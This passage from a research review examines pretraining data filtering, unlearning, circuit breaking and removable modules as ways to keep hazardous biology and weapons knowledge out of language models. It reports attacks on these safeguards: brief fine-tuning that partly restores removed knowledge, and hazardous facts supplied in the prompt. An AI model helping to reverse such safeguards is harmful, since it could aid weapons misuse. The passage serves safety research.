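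In their online summary, O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models' scores rose but stayed noticeably below the unfiltered model's. The model with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's score after only a little of this training.

Both kinds of model improved, but at different speeds. Tests of relearning speed therefore require a comparison with filtered models.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) compared the unlearning method RMU with data filtering, using a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They measured loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. After RMU, the model needed 13 million tokens of biology articles to return to the unfiltered model's loss on biology, while models pretrained without those articles needed 85 to 92 million.

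The difference is sometimes smaller. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. In their 1.8-billion-parameter models, removing whole documents gave only 1.5 times as much resistance as RMU, while removing individual medical words and phrases gave 13 times as much.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found much less resistance in absolute terms. Their 1-billion-parameter filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers. That target was probably easy to reach, because the unfiltered model had learned its medicine from web pages, so a filtered model could catch up partly by picking up the style and vocabulary of journal articles. Matching the loss also doesn't show that the filtered model could answer exam questions equally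 well.

Glarou and Jaggi raised the requirement to about 2.1 million tokens by adding suppression during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical text. This may be a better safeguard, but it makes the model a worse reference for how a model without the knowledge performs. Before any further training, it did worse on medical questions than the model made with filtering alone, so missing knowledge doesn't fully explain its poor performance.

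Filtering is not necessarily permanent. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one of O'Brien and colleagues' longest training runs would cost about $50 in computing. They describe such a run as enough to reverse the filter, although the filtered models had not fully caught up by the end of those runs.

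O'Brien and colleagues agree that 10,000 steps is not many, and they call the result resistance rather than robustness. They think an attacker would find good training data harder to get than computing power. Even WMDP's fairly harmless material was expensive to compile, and material on real weapons would be harder to collect. But nobody has measured how much data an attacker would need, or how good it would have to be.

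### Answers supplied in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether the filtered models could use hazardous information provided in the prompt. They had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then asked the models each question with and without its abstract. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the abstracts were included.

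A filtered model lacks certain facts but can still read and apply them, so it could help with tasks that require knowledge not stored in its weights. This matters for models that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could find the documents without the model, which limits how much the model adds. However, a model might still save that person time or explain what they didn't understand.

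Circuit breaking had the opposite effect. Models treated with it did badly even when the abstract contained the answer. A model that only lacked a fact should be able to find it in the abstract, so this failure suggests damaged processing. Combining filtering with circuit breaking protected against both kinds of question, but no combination the researchers tested held up when they both trained the models further and supplied the abstracts.

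Rathi and Radford's chat models, trained on filtered data, still used medical words in their written answers but rarely used them correctly. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

Filtered models can also learn to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model that had never seen the medical words refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the ordinary ones. A refusal is therefore not evidence that a model knows the answer. The researchers suspect that refusing was easy to learn because the model only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones.

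### Anthropic's experiment

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, ran a similar experiment at Anthropic. They used a classifier to score training documents for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then removed those that scored above a threshold. They pretrained pairs of models, one on the filtered text and the other on the same number of documents of unfiltered text.

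Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction relative to a random baseline, because it counts only the part of the score above 25%:

relative reduction = (33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 = 33%

By the same measure, O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter reduced scores on the full WMDP-Bio test by 46%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the models, filters and questions all differ. The choice of baseline also matters a lot when scores are this low. If a model with none of the knowledge would score 28% by comparing the answer options, Anthropic's filter removed 2.9 of the 5.7 points above that baseline, or about half.

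Anthropic gives a margin of ±0.4 points for each score but doesn't explain what the margin covers. If the questions are treated as a sample, the standard error of the drop would be about 1.1 points for all of WMDP, or 1.6 for biology and chemistry alone. The drop is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Chen and colleagues found no clear harm to general knowledge, natural science, code or prose across the thresholds they tried, while the mathematics results were noisy. They also found that a large model prompted to spot harmful text did best on a test set of artificial documents, but the filter that used it as a second check slightly raised the hazardous-knowledge score, probably because real web pages differed too much from the artificial ones.

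Chen and colleagues showed that filtering lowers a WMDP score, but they did not test whether later training would raise it again.

### Knowledge confined to removable parts

Filtering has two practical drawbacks. A developer who wants one model for the public and another for approved biologists has to pretrain twice, and the whole model learns from any hazardous document the filter misses. Shilov and colleagues tried to avoid both problems by reserving part of the network for the hazardous subject from the start of pretraining.

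In each layer of their Wikipedia model, the researchers reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved parts. For some of the other articles, they switched those parts off so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved parts to zero.

The resulting model was worse at predicting biology articles than either filtered model, and it took 92 million tokens to relearn them, the same number as the more strictly filtered model. It also lost a small amount of general ability, equivalent to about 5% of the training compute.

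The method also tolerates labelling mistakes. Once the reserved parts have begun to specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes those parts rather than the rest of the model. Shilov and colleagues saw this in a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the knowledge to remove.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. They added a small module to each layer for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in the programming language Lisp. After a single training run, they could remove the modules for any combination of these subjects. In a model with 800 million parameters, trained on completely labelled data, this worked about as well as pretraining a separate filtered model for each combination.

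Removing modules worked better than filtering when only half the training data was labeled. Roland and colleagues compared each model with an ordinary one partway through its training. The filtered model predicted the unwanted subjects as well as the ordinary model did 85% of the way through training, while the model with its modules removed did only as well as the ordinary model at 60%.

Jin and colleagues added removable experts to finished models. Those models had already learned the hazardous material throughout their original parameters, so removing the experts left much of it behind. The modules used by Shilov's and Roland's groups were present from the start of training, so they can collect most of the knowledge before it spreads. Neither group reports WMDP scores. Shilov and colleagues say their models were too small for the test to be meaningful, and Roland and colleagues used loss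 instead.

### Small models and larger ones

O'Brien and colleagues' models were weak for their size. Even the unfiltered one scored far below the four open-weight models in Meta's 2026 report, which all got at least 78% on WMDP-Bio. A filter that works on a model with little hazardous knowledge might work less well on one that learns more from each document.

The evidence on scale is encouraging so far. Roland and colleagues pretrained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that the performance gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size on the removed subjects but stayed small on the rest. They suggest that small models predict virology papers mostly through general language skill, which filtered models also have, while larger models gain more from learning the subject itself.

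Rathi and Radford saw the same trend in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, a model trained with document filtering was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute. With word-level filtering, the model was only about as good as an unfiltered one trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the compute.

However, none of these follow-ups used a model as large as O'Brien and colleagues' model. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that get past a filter. They cite GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, which picked up some basic French from stray quotations.

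Even a good filter misses some relevant documents. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list caught 98% of those in a labelled test set. At that rate, if a million of their 410 million web documents had been relevant, about 20,000 would have got through. A larger model might also work out missing facts from the ordinary biology and chemistry that a filter leaves in, but no experiment here tests how much it could work out.

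### Proxy questions and lost knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues built their filter's keyword list from the same collection of papers that the WMDP-Bio questions drew on, so the list was especially likely to catch material covered by the test. The drop in score may therefore overstate how much other hazardous biology the models failed to learn. WMDP also leaves out the most sensitive facts, so the experiment can't show directly whether the filter removed them.

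Filtering also removes much harmless text. The researchers used a language model to check about 75,000 web documents that the keyword list had flagged, and only about 11% contained the kind of material they wanted to remove. The list included terms as ordinary as "bioinformatics". MMLU scores fell by only 1.7 points with the strong filter, but a broad exam could fail to detect losses that would matter to a vaccine researcher.

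Rathi and Radford saw a small loss in biology when they filtered out medicine, and Roland and colleagues caution that no method can cleanly separate subjects that overlap heavily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers filtering effective against some unwanted capabilities but lists cost, filtering errors and harm to training data quality among the difficulties.

Filtered models are also expensive to use as a reference. The 40% score that O'Brien and colleagues measured applies to their architecture and training text, and a stronger model without the knowledge could score quite differently. To find the right figure for a commercial model, its developer would have to pretrain a second copy on filtered text. O'Brien and colleagues did their pretraining under a computing contract worth $476,000, and pretraining a leading model would cost far more.
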